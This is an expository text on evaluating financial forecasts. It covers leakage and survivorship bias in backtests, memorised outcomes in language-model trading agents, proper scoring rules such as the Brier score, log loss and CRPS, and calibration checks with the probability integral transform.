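| Scaling uses statistics from the full sample | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In all these backtests, the training years came before the test years. The leaks that mattered came from including prices from later the same day, or from the next few days, in the inputs. A Sharpe ratio near 20 is absurd for a portfolio of large shares, so anyone should notice it. A weaker leak that raises the ratio from 0.5 to 1.5 is more dangerous because the result looks plausible.

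Scaling usually means subtracting an input's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Both figures should come from the training data alone, because full-sample figures include the test period. Across all the models Zhang and colleagues tried, using full-sample figures changed the Sharpe ratio by between −0.14 and +0.38. The mistake could matter more for a model that works with price levels. Dividing every price by the highest one in the full sample reveals how far today's price is below a future peak.

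### Revised figures and late news

Information about an event often becomes available only after the event's date. A company's accounts for March come out weeks later, and the company may correct them after that. If a database stores only the corrected figure under "March", a backtest will use it in an April forecast, before it was published. To prevent this, the database should store each version of a figure with its publication time.

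*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of trading systems built on large language models. Of the 14 studies to which the question of timing applied, none fully documented when its inputs became available. The results may still be right, but readers cannot rule out that the systems used future information.

Wang (2026) shows in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* that a few hours' difference in timing can make a losing rule look profitable. He tested a simple rule that buys a share for one day after a headline reports that the company beat estimates or raised its outlook, and bets against the share after a miss or a cut. On 2026 data, with headlines matched to prices by calendar date and trades from close to close, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (0.32%) per trade over 444 trades. When Wang matched the headlines by publication time and traded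 from the next open, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade over 458 trades.

The difference came from 178 headlines that appeared after the market closed. Matching by date paired each one with a closing price from before the news, so the backtest bought at a price that was no longer available. Those trades earned 103.0 basis points each when matched by calendar date and lost 8.3 each when matched by publication time.

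Trading at the same day's close made almost no difference in the table above because Zhang and colleagues used only prices and volumes up to the close, which contain nothing about the evening's announcements. The same shortcut ruins a backtest when the data include those announcements.

### Companies known to have lasted

A backtest has survivorship bias when it covers only companies that the tester already knows survived or prospered. Wang's benchmark uses 56 of today's largest American companies. An equal-weighted portfolio of them returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Nobody could have drawn up that list at the start of 2020, since some of the companies are on it because they did well afterwards. The portfolio beat the fund by 6.2 percentage points in 2022 but trailed it by 0.7 points in 2026, when the selection benefited little from hindsight.

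To avoid survivorship bias, the tester needs a list of the shares that were eligible at each forecast date, including those that later went bankrupt or left the exchange, and a rule for what an investor would have received for the shares that departed. Xu and colleagues found neither historical lists nor any method for handling departed shares in the 14 backtests to which the question applied. One system, FinCon, included only companies with more than 800 news articles over the training and test periods combined, so the shares it could trade depended partly on future press coverage.

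Comparing two strategies on the same list is safer than comparing one of them with the index, because the list's bias helps both. But the bias can still help one more than the other, for example if one holds past winners.

### What Wang's trading agents earned

Wang's main experiment tests trading agents, programs that send prices and news to a language model and carry out the orders it returns. Each agent starts with $100,000 and can hold up to ten of the 56 stocks at a time. After every fifth market close, it receives only headlines published before that close, chooses its trades, and makes them at the next open with realistic trading costs.

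The six models are GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Llama 3.2 3B. They range from a small open model to mid-size commercial ones, so the results say little about the largest models. Wang ran them 91 times in all, over a rally (January to November 2026), a bear market (2022) and a crash with a rebound (2020). Some runs were "blind", with company names and dates hidden. These are the average returns in the blind runs, with three simple alternatives for comparison:

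| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| All 56 shares equally | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
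| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

All six models beat the fund in 2022. The agents kept on average only 44% of their money in shares that year, so they had less to lose, and the result may not show skill.

To separate skill from exposure, Wang estimated how much of each return came from the general market and from three styles: small companies, growth companies and recent winners. The rest is called alpha. Exposure accounted for 78% of the return in the median run, and none of the 91 alphas was statistically significant.

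That result alone is weak evidence, because an alpha estimated from one year of data has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A single run could therefore detect only an alpha of about 14% a year or more. The average alpha over all runs, which is better evidence, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so any positive average alpha is likely to be tiny.

The individual trades support the same conclusion. Wang compared each of the 9,101 purchases and sales with the same trade in a randomly chosen share from the same sector on the same day. An agent without skill would rank at the 50th percentile of these random trades on average, and these agents ranked at the 54th.

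Results also varied a lot by chance. Two runs of the same model in the same period that differed only in the random seed (the number that sets the random choices) ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, and three of the six had a single blind run in each period, so the table is no basis for ranking the models.

The headlines seem to have had no effect on the return. In tests with GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, removing them changed the return by −0.3 points on average, with an interval from −3.4 to +2.7. Showing the agents the evening's headlines too early did not help either, because their orders still went through the next morning at prices that reflected the news. The headline rule profited from seeing headlines early only because it also traded at the price from before the news.

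### Memory in language models

A language model learns from text that ends at its training cutoff. For any earlier date, that text may include both the day's news and later reports of what the market did next. Filtering headlines by publication time, even to the minute, does not remove anything the model learned about those outcomes in training.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives the example of Kodak, the photography company. On 28 July 2020 Kodak announced a government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date of the rise, and asked whether the share price went up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of 99.99%.

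Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, compared with 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.24 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B. For periods after GPT-5.6 Luna's training cutoff, its correlation was 0.25, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.55, so the true correlation may be zero.

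However, the memory did not lead to better trading. Agents that saw real names and dates earned 1.3 points more than blind ones, but they also had more exposure to the market, and their alphas were not significant more often. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts did not improve when Wang added the names. Other researchers have found that memory inflates results in other tasks, so a tester cannot assume it is harmless.

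### Remedies for memory

The surest way to keep future information out is to test only on dates after the model's training cutoff, but a recent model has only a few months of such dates, usually too few to show skill. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) instead compares a model's excess return before and after the cutoff and treats a fall as a sign that the model remembered past outcomes. Xu and colleagues object that market conditions also differ between the two periods, so a fall alone does not prove that memory was the cause.

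Another solution is to train models only on text from before the period being tested. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, one for each yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024. They had the models rate 61,290 news items as good or bad for a company's share price, then simulated buying after good news and betting against the share after bad news. The Sharpe ratio was 3.20 when the model with the previous year's cutoff rated each year's news, and 3.65 when the 2024 model rated all the years.

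The later model's ratings also predicted returns beyond what the earlier models' ratings could, by 26.4 basis points for each standard deviation of the difference between the ratings. Part of this effect may reflect a slightly better model, since the 2024 version scored 41.8 on general tests, against 39.4 for the 2013 version. The main limit is that DatedGPT models have only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so they cannot show how a much larger model would have done without its memory.

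Gao and colleagues offer a test for existing models. For each company and date they ask the same bare question as in the Kodak example, with "unknown" as a third permitted answer. The probabilities of "up" and "down" added together measure recall. They then fit

next-day return = β₁ × signal + β₂ × recall + β₃ × (signal × recall) + error

where the signal is the model's rating of a headline. If β₃ is positive, the ratings predict returns better where recall is stronger, which suggests that memory is helping. On 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, an increase of one standard deviation in recall strengthened the signal's effect by about 32%. Recall fell to practically zero in 2024, after the model's cutoff, and the extra effect lost its significance.

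The test detects contamination but does not measure how much of a backtest's profit comes from it. The result may also be confounded, because models recall heavily reported days best and headlines may predict larger moves on those days anyway. The 2024 data cannot settle this because recall hardly varied that year.

FinCAD, which Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, propose, tries to remove the memory while the model is answering. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a score. FinCAD runs the model twice, once with the market data and once with a prompt designed to bring out what it remembers, and combines the scores:

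adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Here α is the strength of the correction, not the alpha of investment returns. It rises when the model is unusually confident about a particular company on a particular date.

FinCAD cut the final value of Qwen2.5-14B's simulated investments in five famous shares over 2010–2020 by 45% on average. It barely changed the results for 2025, which is after the model's cutoff. Li and colleagues also ranked eleven models by their Sharpe ratios before and after the cutoff. FinCAD raised the average correlation between the two rankings from 0.779 to 0.846. Hiding company names instead lowered it to 0.547, and telling the models to ignore later knowledge lowered it to 0.482.

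The 45% may not all have been foresight. In all five cases, Qwen2.5-14B ended with less than an investor who held each share, even without the correction. FinCAD's effect may have been partly to make the model less willing to own shares that were rising. Li and colleagues say that the removal is only partial and that they cannot separate memory from reasoning in a given result. They tested only models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, with one seed each, and the method needs access to the model's internal scores.

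In *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, Merchant and Levy (2025) adjust a large model's scores using two small helper models, one trained on the material to forget and one on the material to keep. This reduced the large model's recall of company mergers. The method can fail when the helpers and the large model use different answer formats, because the correction then reflects the format instead of the content.

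### Finding a leak

A backtest that looks too good should raise the suspicion of a leak before any hope of profit. Different leaks leave different traces:

| Leak | How it shows itself |
|---|---|
| Training outcomes that run into the test period | Accuracy drops when the tester leaves a gap |
| Future data in the inputs | Forecasts change when the tester alters later data |
| Trades at a price from before the information | Profit vanishes when trades move to the next open |
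| News matched by calendar date | Profit comes mostly from headlines after the close |
| Revised figures | Accuracy drops with the figures as first published |
| Survivorship | The whole list of shares beats the index, and by more in earlier years |
| Memory in a language model | The model gives past moves correctly from a name and a date |

Altering later data is the most general check for leaks, and the tester doesn't need a theory about where the leak might be. They replace all data after a chosen day with random values and rerun the backtest. All inputs and forecasts up to that day should stay exactly the same.

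The check can miss leaks if the replacement doesn't start on a day when the agents make decisions. Wang planted four kinds of leak in each of twelve recorded runs, 48 in all. With the replacement starting at fixed points in each period, the check missed 12 leaks, all in 2026, because none of that year's points fell on a decision day. With the starting points moved to decision days, it caught all 48. The check cannot detect memory, because memory is in the model and not in the data.

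A short checklist for running or judging a backtest:

- Every input has a publication time, and no forecast uses a later one.
- Every training outcome was known when the model was fitted.
- Scaling and the choice of settings use no test data.
- Trades take place at prices that were still available after the forecast.
- The list of shares dates from the time of each forecast and includes later failures.
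- The no-change forecast, or another simple benchmark, faces the same dates and data.
- For a language model, the report names the exact version and its training cutoff, gives results before and after the cutoff separately, and covers several runs.
- The tester has planted a leak on purpose and confirmed that the checks catch it.

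## Scoring a forecast that gives probabilities

A backtest without leaks produces a list of forecasts and the outcomes that followed. If each forecast is a single number, the tester can average the errors. A forecast that gives a whole distribution has no single error to average, and one outcome is rarely enough to judge it.

Suppose a share's daily returns are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a volatility of 1%. Three forecasters each predict a normal distribution with mean zero, but with volatilities of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. One way to compare them on a given day is by the probability density each gave to the actual return, which is the height of the forecaster's bell curve at that point. The 0.5% forecaster has the tallest curve near zero and scores highest when the share moves by less than 0.68%, which happens on half of all days. The 2% forecaster scores highest when the share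 moves by more than 1.36%, which happens on 17% of days. The forecaster with the correct volatility scores highest on only 32% of days.

A tester who counted daily wins would therefore probably pick the wrong forecaster, even after a thousand days. Averaging a suitable penalty works better because it accounts for the size of each win. The 0.5% forecaster wins by a little on calm days but loses by a lot on turbulent ones.

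### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a loss function for probability forecasts. It assigns a penalty S(F, y) to a forecast distribution F when the outcome is y. (Some authors reverse the sign, so that higher is better.) The tester averages the penalty over many dates and prefers the forecaster with the lower average. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to the same set of situations. A forecaster tested in a calm year can get a lower average penalty than one tested in a turbulent year, even with worse forecasts.

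The penalty should also give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believe. Write S(F, G) for the expected penalty when a forecaster states F and the true distribution is G. The rule is proper if

S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for every F and G

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F = G. A forecaster who believes G can then expect to do no better than by stating G.

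The oldest example is the Brier score, from 1950, for events that either happen or don't. If p is the stated probability that a share will rise, and Y is 1 if it rises and 0 if it doesn't, the penalty is (p − Y)². With a true probability of q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and (p − q)² reaches its minimum of zero only when p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

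The absolute error |p − Y| is improper because it rewards exaggeration. If the true probability of a rise is 55%, a forecaster who reports 55% has an expected absolute error of 0.495, while one who claims to be certain of a rise has a lower one, 0.45.

A rule can also be proper without being strictly proper. One example, from Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, is the squared error of the forecast's mean. The three forecasters above all state a mean of zero, so they get the same squared error every day, and more data would not help tell them apart.

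### The common rules and their formulas

A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of exactly 0.25, and a perfect forecaster gets 0. A forecaster of market direction is unlikely to average far below 0.25. In the earlier GBM example, the chance of a rise over two weeks was 52.4%, and a forecaster who knew this would have an expected score of 0.2494.

The logarithmic score, or log loss, is −ln f(y), where f(y) is the density that the forecast gave to the outcome. For a normal forecast with mean μ and volatility σ, Gneiting writes it as

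½ ln(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

The first term penalises a wide forecast, and the second penalises a miss according to its size relative to the stated volatility. If the forecaster gave zero density to the outcome that occurred, the penalty is infinite.

The log score can show which of two models is closer to the true density of returns, even when that density is unknown. Bao, Lee and Saltoğlu (2007), in *Comparing Density Forecast Models*, measure the distance between a model's density f and the true density g as the average of ln g(y) − ln f(y), where y is the observed return. Subtracting one model's distance from another's cancels ln g(y) and leaves only the difference in their average log scores. They used this method to compare 80 models of daily returns on the S&P 500 and NASDAQ indices. They found strong evidence against a standard model with normal returns and clustered volatility, and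 in favour of models that allow for lopsided returns and longer-lasting volatility.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) starts from F(x), the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than x:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome was no higher than x and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is therefore the Brier score for the event "no higher than x", added up over every possible threshold x. It also equals

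E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution. For a forecast that names a single value with certainty, this is just the absolute error, and the CRPS is always in the units of the outcome.

The second form is convenient for simulations. The GBM studies described earlier averaged many simulated paths into one price, which discarded their spread. A tester can instead keep the simulated prices, take their average distance from the actual price, and subtract half the average distance between pairs of simulated prices.

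For a normal forecast, *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) derives both terms exactly. With z = (y − μ)/σ, they combine to give

CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is no higher than z. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* describes free software that computes such formulas for many distributions, including the normal and the lognormal.

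Some forecasts state only one quantile, a level that the outcome should fall below with a given probability τ. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the usual case in finance. For a stated quantile v, the quantile loss is

τ(y − v) if y is above v, and (1 − τ)(v − y) if y is below it

At τ = 1%, each percentage point by which the return falls below the forecast quantile adds 99 times as much to the loss as a point above it, so the true 1% quantile has the lowest expected loss. The CRPS is twice the average quantile loss over all levels τ from 0 to 1.

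A range from L to U that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α has its own rule, the interval score:

(U − L) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the range)

For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so the forecaster pays the full width every time and ten times the size of any miss.

### Two proper rules can disagree

For each of the three forecasters, the expected log loss is ln σ + 1/(2σ²), where σ is the forecast volatility in percent and the constant ½ ln(2π) is left out. The expected CRPS is √(2(1 + σ²)/π) − σ/√π, because the difference between a draw from the forecast and the actual return has variance 1 + σ². The table also gives the scores for a day when the share price doesn't change and a day when it moves by 2%.

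| Stated volatility | Log loss, 0% day | Log loss, 2% day | Expected log loss | CRPS, 0% day | CRPS, 2% day | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −0.693 | 7.307 | 1.307 | 0.117 | 1.718 | 0.610 |
| 1% (true) | 0.000 | 2.000 | 0.500 | 0.234 | 1.453 | 0.564 |
| 2% | 0.693 | 1.193 | 0.818 | 0.467 | 1.205 | 0.656 |

Log loss and CRPS both rank the forecast with the true volatility first, as any strictly proper scoring rule must. But log loss ranks the 0.5% forecast last, while CRPS ranks the 2% forecast last.

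The log loss heavily penalizes the forecaster who gave a standard deviation of 0.5% when the price moves 2%. The move is four of that forecaster's standard deviations, and the penalty grows with the square of this number. With the CRPS, the penalty for a large miss grows only in proportion to the size of the miss.

The ranking by CRPS also depends on its units. Ziegel (2025) explains in *Proper scoring rules* that a forecast's expected CRPS exceeds the best possible one by the integral of (F(x) − G(x))². Swapping the forecast and the truth leaves this excess unchanged, and doubling both volatilities doubles it. The excess from forecasting 2% volatility when the truth is 1% is therefore exactly twice the excess from forecasting 0.5%.

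More data would not settle the disagreement, because proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with infinitely many outcomes, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out. In *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) show that a broad class of proper rules, including both of these, penalizes overestimating and underestimating unequally. They add that a forecaster can use this asymmetry to hedge when the distribution may shift.

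### Choosing a rule

Since every real model is imperfect, the choice of scoring rule can determine which model scores best. The tester should choose the rule before seeing any scores, based on what the forecast is for.

| Use of the forecast | Suitable rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a rise, or of some other event | Brier score | Barely separates 0.1% from 1% |
| A loss limit such as VaR | Quantile loss at that level | Ignores the size of losses the model expects beyond the limit |
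| A range for planning | Interval score | Ignores the shape of the distribution |
| Whole distribution, where surprises are costly | Log score | A few extreme days can decide the average |
| Whole distribution, especially from simulations | CRPS | Turbulent periods dominate the average |

A bank that holds just enough capital to survive its forecast losses is at greater risk if it relies on the 0.5% forecaster than on the 2% one, so the log score's ranking suits it better. A user who cares about typical errors in percentage points may prefer the CRPS.

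The weakness of the CRPS matters for markets because volatility clusters. Even a perfect normal forecast has an expected CRPS of 0.564σ, so a day with 3% volatility counts six times as much as one with 0.5%. The scaled CRPS divides E|X − y| by the forecast's own spread, E|X − X′|, and adds half the logarithm of that spread. *Fast and robust cross-validation-based scoring rule inference for spatial statistics* (2024) gives its formula for a normal forecast. Its expected values for the three forecasters are 1.295, 1.060 and 1.198, so, like the log score, it penalizes the 0.5% forecast most.

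If the forecast is used for a single known decision, the tester can also score it by the money made or lost. They work out the best action under each forecast and record what it would have earned. Tsyplakov shows that such a score is always proper, because forecasting the true distribution leads to the action with the highest expected payoff. The score is not strictly proper, because two different forecasts can lead to the same action. Forecasts of volatility alone have their own loss function, QLIKE, which a later section covers.

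### Why counting hits rewards vague intervals

Many reports on interval forecasts give only the share of outcomes that fell inside the interval. Tsyplakov contrasts an expert who forecasts that the euro will be worth between 1.39 and 1.41 dollars at the end of the year with one who forecasts between 0.5 and 2.0. The second expert will almost certainly be right, but the range is so wide that it gives almost no information.

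The interval score makes this vagueness expensive. Here are four versions of an 80% interval for a daily return that is normal with a volatility of 1%:

| Stated interval | Outcomes inside | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.5% | 38% | 4.96 |
| ±1.28% (true) | 80% | 3.51 |
| ±3% | 99.7% | 6.01 |
| ±10% | practically 100% | 20.00 |

Requiring the share of hits to be close to 80%, instead of as high as possible, would help, but a forecaster could still cheat by giving an extremely wide interval on four days out of five and an extremely narrow one on the fifth. About 80% of outcomes would fall inside the intervals, which would contain no information about the market. The hit rate is useful for checking forecasters' calibration, the subject of the next section, but not for ranking them.

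### Scoring only the crashes

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) note in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that after the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press gave a lot of attention to economists who had foreseen it. If forecasters expect the public to judge them only after disasters, always predicting disaster is a good strategy.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrate this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and a random part with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and states the correct distribution around it. The unconditional forecaster knows only the long-run distribution. The "extremist" has the same information as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes to every forecast. The table shows each forecaster's average CRPS over all outcomes and over the highest 5%, followed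 by a weighted version of the score.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% only | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores better than the perfect forecaster when only the extreme outcomes are scored. The ranking also reverses under the log score. The simulation uses unusually high outcomes, but the distributions are symmetric, so crashes would give the same result. The problem disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, but market returns are not.

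A proper scoring rule stops being proper if the tester selects days by their outcome. Lerch and colleagues cite a general result: if the tester multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome, the best forecast becomes a density proportional to w(y)g(y) instead of the true density g(y). Suppose the tester scores only days when the share with 1% volatility falls by more than 2%. Such falls happen on 2.3% of days, but the best forecast would give them a probability of 100%. The three forecasters' average log losses on those days are 10.80, 2.87 and 1.41, so the 2% forecaster wins easily, even though the true volatility is 1%.

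A tester can legitimately select days by the forecast, because the sample then includes the false alarms. For example, the tester can take all the days on which a model gave a crash at least a 10% chance and count how many crashes followed.

Weighted scoring rules emphasise crashes while still counting every day. The threshold-weighted CRPS puts the weight on the thresholds instead of the outcome:

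∫ w(x)(F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

If w(x) is 1 below −2% and 0 elsewhere, the tester adds up the Brier scores for every threshold below −2%, such as −3% and −4%. Each calm day worsens the score of a forecaster who predicted a crash. In the simulation, where the weight covers the highest 5%, this method puts the extremist back in last place.

The censored likelihood score applies the same idea to the log score. On a crash day the penalty is −ln f(y), as usual. On any other day it is −ln(1 − c), where c is the stated probability of a crash. The expected scores of the three forecasters become 0.246, 0.088 and 0.201, again without the constant, so the true volatility once more has the lowest expected penalty.

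A drawback of weighting is that it ignores some of what the forecasts got right or wrong outside the region of interest. Lerch and colleagues found that the ordinary log score was often better at telling a true distribution from a false one, even when the interest was in extremes. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues that weighted rules can still help when a model is good in the region that matters and poor outside it, which is realistic for a risk model whose makers care only about large losses. These weighted rules cannot score models that give only single numbers, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers a counterpart that can.

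No scoring rule can show whether a forecast gets the far tail right. Waghmare and Ziegel report that for any distribution, there is another with a different kind of tail whose expected score is as close as one likes. A good average score over ten years is therefore weak evidence that a forecast gives the right probability of a once-in-a-century crash.

### A contest between forecasts of share prices

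*Density forecast comparisons for stock prices* (Fan, Sandri and Taylor, 2015) uses the log score to compare six sets of forecasts for 17 large American shares in the Dow Jones index. The forecasts covered 2003 to 2012 and were made for one day, one week, two weeks and one month ahead.

Four of the six sets came from option prices. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price, and it costs more when traders expect larger moves. The Black–Scholes model, which assumes GBM, turns an option's price into a volatility, which then gives a distribution for the share price. The Heston model does the same but lets volatility vary randomly. The third method, HAR, predicted volatility from squared five-minute returns over the past day, week and month, without using option prices.

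Each method also had a corrected version. Distributions from option prices tend to be too wide because sellers charge extra for bearing the risk of volatile markets. For IBM, only 5.1% of next-day prices landed in the top tenth of the Heston forecasts. The correction reshapes each forecast based on where past prices landed in earlier forecasts, using only data available by the forecast date.

The corrected Black–Scholes forecasts had the best log score in 58 of the 68 combinations of stock and horizon, by the paper's count. A later version, Fan, Taylor and Sandri (2017), gives the figure as 87%, which is 59 of 68. Black–Scholes, the simplest option model, therefore beat the Heston model, and for most of the stocks it was also ahead before the correction.

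The figures for IBM show where the gain came from. These are total log scores for one-day forecasts over 2,487 days, relative to uncorrected HAR, with the sign reversed so that higher is better:

| Method | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0 | 124.1 |
| Black–Scholes | 33.0 | 128.5 |
| Heston | −9.3 | 113.2 |

A gain of 128.5 is 0.052 a day, so the winning method gave the actual price about 5% more density on a typical day. Nearly all of the gain came from the correction. The gap of 4.4 between corrected Black–Scholes and corrected HAR was not statistically significant, so there is little evidence that option prices improved one-day forecasts for IBM.

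The 2015 tables also contain an apparent error. Nine companies, including Hewlett-Packard, Intel and Walmart, have the same one-day score for uncorrected HAR, −2,395.3, which different shares could not plausibly produce. If the error is only in this baseline, the ranking of the other five methods should still hold, because they are all measured against it. The result may not apply to indices. Fan and his co-authors cite earlier work on the S&P 500 in which five-minute returns did better for the next day and options did better only for two to four weeks ahead.

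### The FinBench pilot

*FinBench* (Ghosh and Devarakonda, 2026) applies proper scoring rules to forecasts by language models. At 9:30, 12:30 and 15:30 New York time, a model gives the probability that a share's price will be higher at 15:55 and an 80% interval for the log return. The model receives only information timestamped no later than the forecast time. The benchmark uses the Brier score for the probabilities and the interval score for the intervals.

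So far Ghosh and Devarakonda have reported only a pilot of 33 forecasts for Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia on 15 January 2025. Six older models made between three and nine forecasts each. GPT-4o got the direction right all nine times and had a Brier score of 0.100. DeepSeek-V3 got two out of three right and scored 0.182, more than half of which came from its one wrong forecast, for Microsoft.

A Brier score of 0.100 is far better than anyone could sustain on market direction. When every direction is right, that score corresponds to giving the correct direction a probability of about 68%. A forecaster who always states 68% must be right 59% of the time to match the 0.25 scored by always stating 50%. The nine forecasts are also far from independent, since they cover three technology companies on the same day and all end at 15:55. Ghosh and Devarakonda call the pilot a sanity check of their software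 and draw no conclusions about which model is better.

One column fails that check. It lists the coverage of the 80% intervals as 0.83 for models with three forecasts, but three intervals can contain only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of their outcomes, so the column must show something else or contain an error.

FinBench also reports skill scores, equal to 1 minus the model's Brier score divided by that of a simple baseline. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. This isn't a problem when the baseline is a coin flip, which always scores 0.25. But FinBench also computes skill for each forecast separately against baselines such as the recent share of rises. If that baseline is 55% and a forecaster believes the chance is 50%, they maximize their expected skill by stating 60%. Calculating skill from Brier scores averaged over many independent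 forecasts nearly removes this incentive to misstate beliefs.

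## Checking whether stated probabilities come true

A proper scoring rule ranks forecasters, but the top-ranked one may still be badly wrong, and the score doesn't show what is wrong with its forecasts. A calibration check compares the stated probabilities with how often the events happened. If a model gives each of many events a 10% chance, about 10% of them should happen.

Checking calibration also helps when proper rules disagree about which of two imperfect forecasts is better. In *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998) prove that users may disagree about which of two wrong distributions is better, but all would choose the true one. They therefore propose testing whether the forecast distributions are correct.

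### The probability integral transform

Forecast distributions can change every day, and each can be checked against only one outcome. The probability integral transform (PIT) puts these outcomes on a common scale from 0 to 1. It is the forecast probability of a return no higher than the one that occurred.

Suppose a model forecasts a normal distribution with a mean of zero for each day's return and updates the volatility every evening. To find the PIT, the tester divides the return by the forecast volatility and looks up the probability that a standard normal variable is no higher than the result:

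| Day | Forecast volatility | Return | Return ÷ volatility | PIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | +0.5% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.20 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 1.2% | +0.3% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.2% | −2.4% | −2.00 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 2.0% | −2.4% | −1.20 | 0.12 |

The share fell by 2.4% on both day 4 and day 5. The model had forecast a 2% chance of a fall at least that large on day 4. It then raised its volatility forecast, which put the chance at 12% for day 5.

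If the forecasts are correct, 10% of returns should fall below the forecast's 10% point, 20% below its 20% point, and so on. The PIT values then spread evenly between 0 and 1. Diebold and colleagues use the stronger result that, for correct forecasts one step ahead, the PIT values are also independent of each other. This holds even if the true distribution changes every day, and the tester doesn't need to know that distribution.

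The proof starts from the joint density of a series of returns, which is the product of each day's density given the past. Changing from returns to PIT values divides each day's true density by the forecast density. If the two are equal every day, every ratio is 1, so the joint density of the PIT values is 1 everywhere, which means they are independent and uniform.

Forecasts overlap when each one is made before the previous one's period ends, so their PIT values are correlated even when the forecasts are correct. For ten-day forecasts made daily, Diebold and colleagues suggest splitting the values into ten series, the first with days 1, 11, 21 and so on, the second with days 2, 12, 22 and so on. The tester checks each series at a tenth of the usual significance level and rejects the model if any series fails. A year of daily forecasts leaves only 25 values in each series, so ten-day forecasts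 take many years to check properly.

### Reading the histogram

A histogram of correct PIT values is flat, apart from random variation. The shape of a histogram that is not flat gives a clue to the fault. This table shows where the PIT values fall when returns are normal with a mean of zero and a volatility of 1%:

| Forecast | Lowest tenth | Middle fifth | Highest tenth | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
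| Correct | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat |
| Volatility of 0.5% | 26% | 10% | 26% | U |
| Volatility of 2% | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | Hump |
| Mean too high by 0.5 points | 22% | 18% | 4% | Downward slope |

A U-shaped histogram means the forecasts are too narrow, because too many returns land in their tails. A hump means they are too wide, and a slope means they are too high or too low on average. Market returns often produce what Diebold and colleagues call a butterfly, with a bump in the middle and a wing at each end. This shape appears when the forecasts use a normal curve but the market has more very quiet days and more extreme days than that curve implies.

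The expected height of the histogram of PIT values at any point is the true density divided by the forecast density. A tester can therefore correct a forecast by multiplying its density by the height of the histogram of past values. Fan and his co-authors applied a similar correction to their share price forecasts. The correction works only if the fault persists, and using a histogram from a short record may make the forecast worse.

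Small samples also produce uneven histograms by chance. With 250 days and ten bars, each bar should contain about 25 values, but counts from 16 to 34 are within the usual 95% range. Even if the model is correct, there is more than a one-in-three chance that at least one bar falls outside that range.

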